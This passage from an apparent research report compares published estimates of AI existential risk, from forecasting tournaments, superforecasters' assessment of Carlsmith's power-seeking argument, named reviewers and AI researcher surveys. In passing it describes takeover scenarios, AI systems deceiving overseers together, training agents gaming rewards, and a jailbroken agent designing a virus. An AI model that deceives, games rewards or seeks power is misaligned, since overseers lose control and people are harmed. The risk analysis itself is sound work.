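The institute followed the XPT with a smaller project in 2023, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%.

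In this project, an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This is much narrower than the usual meaning because it excludes a permanent AI takeover that most people and the economy survive. Anyone who expects such a takeover would give a higher figure for existential catastrophe in the usual sense.

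Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* estimates that one of the best short-term cruxes would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. So the sceptics' low estimate didn't depend on a short-term prediction that events could easily refute.

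The two groups gave much closer estimates of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics' figure is 250 times their estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100. The question covers a much longer period and includes less extreme harms, and the figures don't show how much of the increase comes from each. The sceptics evidently thought AI could do serious harm, though they doubted it would destroy humanity this century.

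Differences in method also help explain why sceptics stay sceptical. The XPT's most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. According to one commenter on the tournament, they disagreed mostly over whether to reason from the details of how AI might develop (the inside view) or from how often comparable things have happened before (the outside view). Humanity has never gone extinct, so someone who takes the outside view starts with a very low probability, and a few years of news about AI may hardly change it.

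### Good Judgment's superforecasters

Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasts by superforecasters, asked a group of them to assess the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The report breaks the danger into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* compares his original estimates with the superforecasters' final medians from May 2023.

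| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation, at a reasonable cost | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in harmful ways, doing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
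| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six steps** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps. Their overall estimate was lower because they were more optimistic about the later steps, especially about whether people would contain the damage before losing control permanently.

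Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives only 0.2%:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.002

Their median for the whole argument was nevertheless 1%. The median for each step can come from a different person, so multiplying those medians doesn't generally give the median of everyone's overall estimates.

In an earlier round, 21 superforecasters worked alone and gave a median estimate of 0.3%. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts. The 1% figure comes from everyone's final answers. The rise may reflect the discussion, the newcomers or both.

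Individual answers from the first round ranged from 0.000002% (1 in 50 million) to 15%. The lowest definite figure came from a superforecaster with AI expertise, who gave only a 0.001% chance that power-seeking AI would do $1 trillion in damage even if the first three steps had happened.

Another superforecaster with AI expertise gave a total of 0.000009%, or about 1 in 11 million. Given the earlier steps, this forecaster put the chance that humanity would permanently lose power at 0.1%, and the chance that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. Carlsmith regards that last step as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. Counting any permanent loss of power as an existential catastrophe would raise the total to about 1 in 11,000. The estimate is therefore below one in a million mainly because of a judgement about value, which a good forecasting record doesn't support.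 The public spreadsheet shows 0.0% for one more forecaster, which may be rounded.

Breaking an argument into steps and multiplying their probabilities can produce estimates that are too low. People may forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, or may hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, and each mistake lowers the product. Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters about this problem, including whether their product differed from the estimate they would give directly.

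The superforecasters gave a higher estimate when asked a simpler question with a later date. They put the chance that AGI will exist by 2070 at 40% and, if it does, the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying the two gives about a 2.4% chance of catastrophe from this scenario alone.

Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own estimate but didn't move far towards the superforecasters' estimates. He found few of the written arguments persuasive and was unsure how much to defer to superforecasters on long-term questions.

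### Which estimates can be compared?

The LEAP and XPT questions about AI catastrophe are the most comparable because they use the same threshold. For 2050, the median estimate was 5% among the XPT's AI experts and 2% among LEAP's experts. The lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because LEAP's expert group includes economists and policy professionals as well as AI specialists.

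The experts' median estimates for 2030 are almost the same, at 0.35% in the XPT and 0.3% in LEAP, but the XPT's experts were looking about eight years ahead and LEAP's only four and a half. Spread evenly over those periods, the risk is about 0.04% a year in the XPT and 0.07% a year in LEAP.

A catastrophe estimate can't be converted into an extinction estimate with a fixed ratio, because the ratio changes with the forecast date. The XPT superforecasters' median for catastrophe was 100 times their median for extinction for 2030, 24 times for 2050, and less than 6 times for 2100. Applying any of these ratios to LEAP's results would produce an extinction estimate that none of its experts gave.

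Good Judgment's estimate of 1% by 2070 is higher than the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, even though it covers a shorter period. The two estimates also cover different outcomes. Carlsmith's argument includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, which would raise Good Judgment's estimate, but it leaves out extinction caused by people who deliberately misuse AI, which would lower it.

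The adversarial collaboration's medians come from two small groups that the institute brought together because they disagreed. The sceptics' 0.12% is a useful low estimate from people who had spent time on the opposing arguments, but it doesn't represent superforecasters or experts in general. Averaging it with the concerned group's 20% would not be very informative, because the result would mostly reflect the groups' equal size.

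MIT's survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), can't be compared with any of these panels. The survey's threshold for a catastrophe is a million deaths. LEAP's is about 800 times higher, and financial damage doesn't count toward it.

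## What are the lowest figures given by named sceptics, including economists?

The lowest figure from a named sceptic is 0.00002%, or about 1 in 5 million. The philosopher David Thorstad gave it in 2021 as the chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Few economists seem to have published a figure. The economist Noah Smith put the chance that AI kills everyone at 0.1%, which is 5,000 times Thorstad's figure.

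### Carlsmith's six premises

Thorstad was reviewing the report on power-seeking AI that Good Judgment's superforecasters later assessed. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out the same six steps more precisely, as premises about what will happen by 2070:

1. People will be able to build "APS" systems at a reasonable cost. The letters stand for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes plans using a model of the world, and the model is reasonably accurate about what power over humans would allow it to do.
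2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas.
5. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
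6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the total is their product. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, for example, gave the first premise 55%. He gave the second 80% if the first is true, so the chance of both is 44%. His next four answers lower the total to 22%, 8.8%, 4.4% and finally 3.5%:

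0.55 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80 ≈ 0.035

Carlsmith's own probabilities for the premises gave an estimate of about 5% in 2021, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. He called the original figure highly unstable. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

### What the reviewers answered

Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects twelve public reviews, ten of them by named people. The estimates range from Thorstad's 0.00002% to AI safety researcher Nate Soares's figure of more than 77%. After Thorstad's, the lowest estimates from named reviewers were Ben Garfinkel's and Leopold Aschenbrenner's.

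| Premise, by 2070 | Tarsney | Aschenbrenner | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 55% | 25% | 30% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 50% | 40% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 40% | 65% | 50% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.5% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 80% | 50% | 75% | 98% |
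| **All six** | **3.5%** | **0.5%** | **0.4%** | **0.00002%** |

Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel expected APS systems to arrive later than Carlsmith expected. Aschenbrenner also thought that people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems deceived people together for a long time. He thought that even if correction failed, the systems' values would probably be only subtly wrong, and might be better than ours. Garfinkel doubted that most goals lead an AI to seek power, and thought developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power.

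These low totals depend partly on timing. If APS systems became feasible and companies had strong reasons to build them, the first two premises would be true and only the other four would matter. Garfinkel's total would then rise from 0.4% to 1.7%, and Aschenbrenner's from 0.5% to 2.6%. The philosopher David Wallace gave only 10% to the first premise and 2% overall, and his total would rise to 21%.

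One of the two anonymous reviewers, an academic computer scientist, gave a total below 0.001%, or less than 1 in 100,000. This is the lowest figure after Thorstad's, but it's hard to interpret. The reviewer gave no probability for the third premise, and their answer to the first could mean either 99% or 0.99%. They put the fifth premise far below 1% and the sixth far below 0.1%, but Carlsmith notes in his summary that they may have misunderstood the sixth. Without that answer, their other answers imply only that the risk is well below 0.5%.

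### How Thorstad reaches 1 in 5 million

Thorstad's six answers multiply to slightly more than his rounded total:

0.75 × 0.20 × 0.001 × 0.30 × 0.005 × 0.98 ≈ 0.00000022

He was more confident than Carlsmith in the first and last premises. His low estimate therefore doesn't come from expecting AI to progress slowly or from thinking that losing control of the future would be acceptable.

Thorstad's total is low almost entirely because of two of his six answers. He gave a 1 in 1,000 chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. If that happens and the damage passes $1 trillion, he gave a 1 in 200 chance that humanity goes on to lose power permanently. Carlsmith answered 40% to both questions. Using Carlsmith's two answers with Thorstad's other four raises the total to 0.7%, which is higher than Garfinkel's or Aschenbrenner's.

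If the first two premises were certain to be true, Thorstad's estimate would be nearly seven times higher, about 1 in 680,000. Most of that increase comes from the second premise, which he gave only a 20% chance of being true.

### His reasons

In his review, Thorstad asked for a better argument that AI systems will seek power, and doubted that humanity would lose power for good. He has since developed the first objection into a paper about instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as power, are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who use this idea run together three claims:

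- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Carlsmith's conclusion depends on the third claim, and Thorstad thinks the usual arguments support only the first. He compares power with money. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back from seizing power for similar reasons. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to care so little about the consequences that it was willing to disempower everyone to achieve its goals.

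A common reply is that developers will build misaligned systems, whose goals differ from the ones people want. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but argues that the degree matters. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it.

He also discusses experiments in which training went wrong. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the misalignment a catastrophe would require.

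He argues that language models understand far more about what people want. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That is fairly weak evidence about the systems that worry Carlsmith. It shows that a model can give the right answer when asked, but a more capable system with bad goals would have a reason to give the same answer. Thorstad acknowledges that such a system would hardly tell us its plans. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also reports recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. None of those cases came close to disempowering humanity, so they don't refute Thorstad's point about degree.

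The paper's conclusion is also more modest than the number in the review. Even if the leading arguments for a claim fail, giving the claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true requires a further judgement about how likely it was before anyone argued for it. Thorstad thinks a claim this strong needs an equally strong argument. Someone who thinks nobody knows how a new kind of intelligent agent will behave could agree with every objection in the paper and still give the third premise a 20% chance.

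### Does multiplying premises make the answer too low?

Carlsmith acknowledges that multiplying the premises' probabilities can give too low an estimate if people struggle to imagine that the earlier premises are true, or avoid very high probabilities. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, whereas six at 99% each give 94%. He adds that the catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false.

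Thorstad's total is tiny because he gave two of the six premises very low probabilities, so hesitation about high probabilities can't explain it.

It is more relevant that people find it hard to imagine the earlier premises being true. Thorstad's 0.5% for the fifth premise assumes that his own 1 in 1,000 outcome has happened and AI has done $1 trillion of damage. Anyone who saw that happen would have good reason to doubt the views that had made it seem so unlikely, including the view that people would regain control. It's easy to forget this and answer as if those views were still well supported.

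Scenarios outside the six premises could matter even more for an estimate this small. Carlsmith gives the example of scientists building an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two to his own 5% for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises. Adding 0.001 percentage points to Thorstad's estimate would make it 46 times larger.

Some reviewers objected to the structure of the argument. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called the 5% estimate much too low. He thought survival required several things to go right, so a fair breakdown would instead multiply the probabilities of the steps to safety. Carlsmith's report includes a few reformulations of the argument, one with only three premises. His probabilities for these, 65%, 35% and 20%, again give about 5%, but he didn't consider this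 much of a test because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

He also points out that using fewer premises, or guessing the overall probability directly, has the opposite problem of hiding how many things must happen. Some outcomes do depend on a long series of events.

### What Thorstad has said since

Thorstad still thinks that "risk is a lot lower than people think it is", as he said in an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. But he was reluctant to make forecasts about AI, and he criticised other sceptics for making ungrounded ones. He said that when someone announces that AI will never do something and it does so six months later, the people who expect rapid progress look good.

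Thorstad also leaves personal probabilities out of his academic papers. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that his arguments don't justify a specific number and that referees would make him remove one. He prefers to show that an argument is inconclusive and let readers decide how much that lowers the probability. The 2021 figure, which he gave when Carlsmith's survey asked for numbers, is therefore unusual for him, and he may not stand by it today.

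Thorstad also has some sympathy for cutoffs. In the interview, he said he thinks we shouldn't care about small probabilities, but that it's hard to state this as a rule without creating a lot of problems. He hasn't settled on a view about fanaticism.

### Yann LeCun's comparisons

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and founded the company AMI Labs, is probably the best-known sceptic among AI researchers. He tends to give comparisons or flat dismissals instead of numbers.

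When the Wall Street Journal asked Yann LeCun, then at Meta, whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he replied that this was "complete B.S.", TechSpot reported. He has also called a "hard takeoff", in which AI far surpasses human ability almost at once, "utterly impossible", though he could believe that and still give other scenarios some weight. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* quoted the "hard takeoff" remark and asked whether LeCun had ever put the overall risk below 0.1%. The commenter's reading was that LeCun considers the problem manageable and thinks people can reconsider later if things look bleak.

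People usually attribute the figure "less than 0.01%" to LeCun. JLW Newsletter (2026) gives this number and also quotes him as saying that extinction by AI is "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". Only the comparison appears as LeCun's own words, so the number may be someone else's attempt to express it as a probability.

If so, it's a loose translation. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs hit the Earth 66 million years ago. One such impact every 66 million years is a chance of about 1 in 660,000 per century, or 0.00015%, far below 0.01%. The chance in a single year is 1 in 66 million. LeCun didn't specify a period, so he could have meant either of these or something else.

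LeCun's most recent comparison is much weaker. In September 2026, Axios reported his view that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The XPT superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. A risk could be a lot lower than either figure and still be hundreds of times higher than the risk from an asteroid.

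### Economists who give a number

*This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* is Shapira's 2026 interview with Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, about how his estimates had changed. In December 2025, Smith had put the risk of total extinction at 0.1%. Looking back, he thought he would have said about 1% for the collapse of civilisation, because it's easier to bring down a civilisation than to kill off a species.

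Smith was thinking of a superintelligent AI with its own goals, which he thought would have very little reason to kill us. He still holds roughly that view. But he admitted that people are bad at estimating small probabilities, and he supported his number mainly by saying that the risk "feels small".

By the 2026 interview, Smith put the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe at about 10%. He now worries most about people using obedient AI agents to do terrible things. In his main scenario, an angry teenager tells a jailbroken agent (one whose safety restrictions he has bypassed) to design a deadly virus and order it from a laboratory. Smith finds it reassuring when agents disobey, because an agent that doesn't always follow instructions is less useful to a murderer and because small incidents warn society before a big one happens.

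This kind of deliberate misuse is exactly what Carlsmith's six premises exclude, so Thorstad's 1 in 5 million doesn't apply to it.

Smith's 10% is an estimate of catastrophe rather than extinction. He expects that some people would survive and doesn't know whether they could rebuild, although his story about the teenager ended with the human race dying. He reached the figure informally, by arguing with several AI models until they raised their estimates from 1.5% to 10%. He then found a 2023 study in which forecasters' answers clustered around either zero or 10%, and concluded that we had "better act as if" the 10% group is right. That is more a reason for caution than evidence about the probability. Neither the 0.1% nor the 10% has a date attached.

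Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long criticised the case for working on AI risk early. Forum commenters have reported that he gives a 1% chance that an AI built by a very small group will rapidly improve itself and take over or destroy the world. They also report a range of 1% to 50% for existential risk from AI more broadly. Even the lowest of these second-hand figures is far from negligible.

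Hanson explains his views mainly in terms of timing. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He compared preparing for it now to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. He thought others overestimated the chance of a sudden takeover by AI, but said it "wasn't a zero probability scenario".

Hanson also considered a scenario in which AI might arrive all at once, at an unknown time, with an average wait of two centuries. The chance of its arrival would then be about 0.5% each year, which he called "pretty high" and a reason to do something. So he wasn't asking people to ignore small probabilities. He expected AI to advance gradually enough that they could wait and learn more before acting, a view that depends heavily on his long timeline.

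### Economists who don't

Other economists discuss the danger without putting a number on it. Smith described a conversation with Chad Jones, who has written about the risk of superintelligence and now expects the worst possibilities to arrive before the best ones. Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan, both sceptical of AI doom, are better known for their arguments than for any probability.

At least one other economist, an academic who focuses on AI, reviewed Carlsmith's report but, Carlsmith notes, declined to make the review public in the same format as the others. Nobody outside the project can check that economist's estimate, which could be the lowest of all or a high one.

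Few figures have been published, and one blogger and one set of second-hand remarks can't represent economists as a whole. The 68 economists in LEAP's early waves are a better guide to what economists believe about AI in general, though they are anonymous.

### Refusing to give a number

Some sceptics refuse on principle to give a figure. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these estimates give speculation a false appearance of precision. It adds that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about extinction by alien invasion. Some people who aren't sceptics also distrust the numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

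A refusal to give a number can't be compared with a cutoff, but someone who refuses still has to decide what to do about the risk. Carlsmith argues that when we care about the future and can influence it, our actions often amount to a bet even if we never make a forecast. Thorstad, for example, wants donors to move money from existential risk to poverty and disease. That advice doesn't require a probability as small as 1 in 5 million, since it could also follow from thinking that the risk is moderate but hard to reduce, or that donors know much more about how to help the poor.

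The table lists the lowest individual figures, starting with the smallest. An estimate passes the credibility test if it has an identifiable source, a definite outcome, a date, and either published reasoning or a forecasting record.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Date | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | Yes |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Below 0.001% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | No: anonymous, with unclear answers |
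| LeCun | Below 0.01% (second-hand) | Extinction | None | No: no date, and perhaps not his number |
| Smith | 0.1% | Extinction | None | No: no date |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | Yes |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | Yes |
| Hanson | 1% (second-hand) | Sudden takeover or destruction by a small group's AI | None | No: no date, and second-hand |
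| Wallace | 2% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | Yes |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | Yes |

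## How many respondents answer zero or close to it?

In the XPT, 7 of 163 participants (4.3%) put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, and about 15 (9%) put it below one in a million. Zeros are more common in surveys of AI researchers. In 2022, a quarter of those surveyed put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI at zero, though many of them probably meant a small chance rather than none.

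The superforecasters' median of 0.38% doesn't show how many of them answered zero or close to it. It would be the same whether everyone below it had answered 0.3% or one in a trillion.

### The lowest forecasts in the XPT

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, went through the individual forecasts and turned each one into an annual risk. The period from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100 is 78 years. If p is the risk over the whole period and a is the risk in each year, assumed constant, then:

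a = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/78)

To recover the original forecasts, we reverse the formula:

p = 1 − (1 − a)^78

For very small risks, this is almost the same as multiplying by 78. The lowest annual figure above zero was 1.28 × 10^-13, which corresponds to a forecast of about 10^-11. The table converts the other figures in the same way and leaves out the seven zeros.

| AI extinction forecast | Annual risk | Risk from 2023 to 2100 |
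|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.28 × 10^-13 | 10^-11 (1 in 100 billion) |
| 5th percentile | 1.21 × 10^-8 | 9.4 × 10^-7 (just under 1 in a million) |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1% |
| 95th percentile | 0.593% | 37% |
| Highest | 3.19% | 92% |

The 5th percentile of the 156 non-zero forecasts is almost exactly one in a million, Borel's cutoff for a single person. About eight of those forecasts are therefore below the cutoff, and adding the seven zeros brings the total to about 15 participants. Counting anyone who answered exactly one in a million would raise that number.

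Nobody gave a forecast between zero and 10^-11, so the seven zeros are the only forecasts below Borel's terrestrial cutoff of 10^-15 or Monton's cutoff of 5 × 10^-16.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

Six of the 88 superforecasters who answered gave zero (about 7%), compared with one of the other 75 participants (about 1%).

The highest superforecaster answer is roughly 100 billion times the lowest non-zero one. At least nine superforecasters, more than a tenth of the group, gave a figure below 2 × 10^-7, which was Thorstad's estimate for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. His estimate looks extraordinarily low next to those of Carlsmith's other named reviewers. The superforecasters were forecasting to 2100, but only for extinction.

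Very low answers were much rarer among the 29 AI experts. Two experts gave answers orders of magnitude below the rest. The other 27 answers were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty, so all were above even Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000. The 15 specialists in existential risk had no outliers for 2100, and their answers differed by only one or two orders of magnitude.

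The share of near-zero answers changes a lot with an earlier date. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million, so at least half of them gave a near-zero answer (one in a million or less). The AI experts disagreed far more about 2030 than about 2100, and their answers for 2030 covered around ten orders of magnitude. Some of them evidently thought AI would become very dangerous, but not within eight years.

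### What does a zero mean?

Taken literally, a probability of zero means the event is impossible and no evidence could change the forecaster's mind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the new evidence. Evidence that is a million times more likely if extinction is coming than if it isn't would raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in a thousand, but it would leave an estimate of zero unchanged.

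The seven participants who answered zero probably didn't all mean it literally. Grilo calls the zeros unreasonable, since nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but supposes the forecasters meant that the risk was astronomically low.

The answers to other XPT questions support that reading:

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Forecasts | Exactly zero | Zeros from superforecasters |
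|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 157 | 5 (3.2%) | 5 |
| AI | 163 | 7 (4.3%) | 6 |
| Nuclear war | 161 | 10 (6.2%) | 8 |
| Natural causes other than disease | 159 | 9 (5.7%) | 6 |

Five superforecasters gave zero as the probability of extinction from any cause. They were probably rounding down, since a literal zero would rule out extinction even from an asteroid like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Such an impact might not kill everyone, but it's hard to believe that five experienced forecasters thought it couldn't.

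In the table, a slightly smaller share of people gave zero for AI than for nuclear war, so the zeros don't seem to come mainly from a belief that dangerous AI in particular is science fiction. But among people who gave a number above zero, the lowest estimates were lower for AI. The 5th percentile for nuclear extinction was about seven times the 5th percentile for AI.

A zero may be a rounded answer, and how it compares with a cutoff depends on the number the forecaster rounded. If a zero stands for one in a billion, it is a thousand times smaller than a cutoff of one in a million but a million times larger than a cutoff of 10^-15. The 4.3% is therefore an upper limit on the share of participants who believed the risk was below 10^-15, and the true share could be zero.

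### What zeros do to an average

Seven zeros have very different effects on the three usual averages.

The seven zeros barely affect the median. With the 163 forecasts ranked from lowest to highest, the median is the 82nd. Dropping the zeros moves it up three or four places in that ranking.

Dropping the zeros raises the mean by about 4%, because it divides the same total by 156 people instead of 163. Grilo reports a mean annual risk of 0.120% without the zeros, so including them would lower it to about 0.115%.

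The geometric mean is the 163rd root of the product of all 163 forecasts, so a single zero makes it zero. Forecasters often like this average for probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude, because a few high answers don't dominate it as they do the arithmetic mean. But anyone who uses it here has to either drop the zeros, as Grilo does, or replace them with a small positive number.

Dropping the zeros removes the most optimistic respondents from the sample, and replacing the zeros makes the result depend on the value chosen. The table starts from Grilo's geometric mean without zeros and shows how it changes if each zero counts as a given risk over the whole 78 years.

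| Treatment of the seven zeros | Geometric mean of annual risk |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.0055% |
| Replace each with 10^-11 | 0.0023% |
| Replace each with 10^-15 | 0.0016% |
| Replace each with 10^-50 | 0.00005% |
| Keep them as zeros | 0 |

Going from the first row to the fourth lowers the average by a factor of about 110, though 156 of the 163 forecasts stay the same. Even setting the zeros at 10^-15 instead of dropping them changes the average by a factor of 3.5. A geometric mean of extinction forecasts isn't very informative unless we know how many zeros there were and how they were handled.

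### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected the largest set of answers from AI researchers through its surveys. In the 2022 survey, 25% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" long-run outcome a probability of 0%, while 48% gave it at least 10%, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. About 27% gave answers in between, and the median was 5%.

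The 2023 survey was much bigger, with 2,778 respondents. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the same median of 5%. They don't give the share who answered exactly zero, or 1% or less, but their other figures set limits on both:

- 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, so about 42% gave less than that. The share answering 1% or less can't be higher than 42%.
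- 64% gave a probability above zero to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The share answering zero for extremely bad outcomes therefore can't be higher than 36%, and it's probably lower, because some of the remaining 36% will have ruled out only the good extreme.

The share of respondents answering zero may have risen since 2022. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% between the two surveys, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. But the pessimists may instead have moderated their answers while the share answering zero stayed the same.

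Low answers were somewhat more common among people with long careers. Of those who had worked in their field for at least 20 years, 52% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. Higher answers were more common among people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Of these, 71% put the chance above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought about the subject little. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may think about it more.

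A zero in these surveys means something different from a zero in the XPT. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", which can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Human extinction was only an example of an extremely bad outcome, and the question had no time limit. A literal zero would be a very strong claim, since it would rule out every extremely bad outcome, at any time, even after machines had surpassed people at every task.

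But the format also encourages rounding. Someone who wanted to enter one in a million would have needed the other four answers to add up to 99.9999%. A respondent who sticks to whole numbers will enter 0% for anything below 0.5%, or 1 in 200. With the same rounding, the median superforecaster in the XPT, at 0.38%, would have entered 0%.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts part of this point in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She would not be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent. She adds, correctly, that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. If a quarter of respondents had entered 0.4% instead of 0%, the mean would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. She also doubts that people who answered 5% meant something tiny, because someone whose estimate was 0.0001% and who wanted to give a whole number would naturally choose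 0% or 1%. But comparing the 0% and 1% answers with cutoffs requires the fractions behind them, which the survey doesn't record.

Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the median and mean for each question.

| Question: how likely is human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from... | Median | Mean |
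|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Only the third question specifies a date. All three cover disempowerment as well as extinction, so a low answer is stronger evidence of optimism than a low answer to a question about extinction alone.

Other surveys suggest that many researchers are less worried. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers whose median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers who study language and computing, 64% disagreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. "Not plausible" might mean 1% to one person and one in a billion to another, so the 64% figure doesn't show how many would give an answer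 near zero.

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. In October 2025, it described the results as "coming soon".

### The public

Members of the public often say that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, at least in the near future. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked people how likely this was. For the next ten years, 66% chose "not at all likely", the lowest option, and for the next 50 years, 46% did. About 3% didn't answer, so those who answered the 50-year question were split almost evenly between "not at all likely" and the higher options.

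We can't tell from a verbal answer which side of a cutoff someone is on. People might choose "not at all likely" because they put the risk at 1%, or because they think the idea is ridiculous. In the XPT, a separate sample of the public gave numerical estimates, and the median probability of extinction from AI was 0.001% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. The 2030 median is ten times the upper limit for near zero, so fewer than half of that sample can have given near-zero answers even for the earliest date.

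In another American survey, Rethink Priorities found that the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 1%, while the median was around 15%. The median alone can therefore hide the many answers near the bottom of the scale. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is put. Grace and colleagues mention a case in which a different format changed the public's answers by nearly six orders of magnitude.

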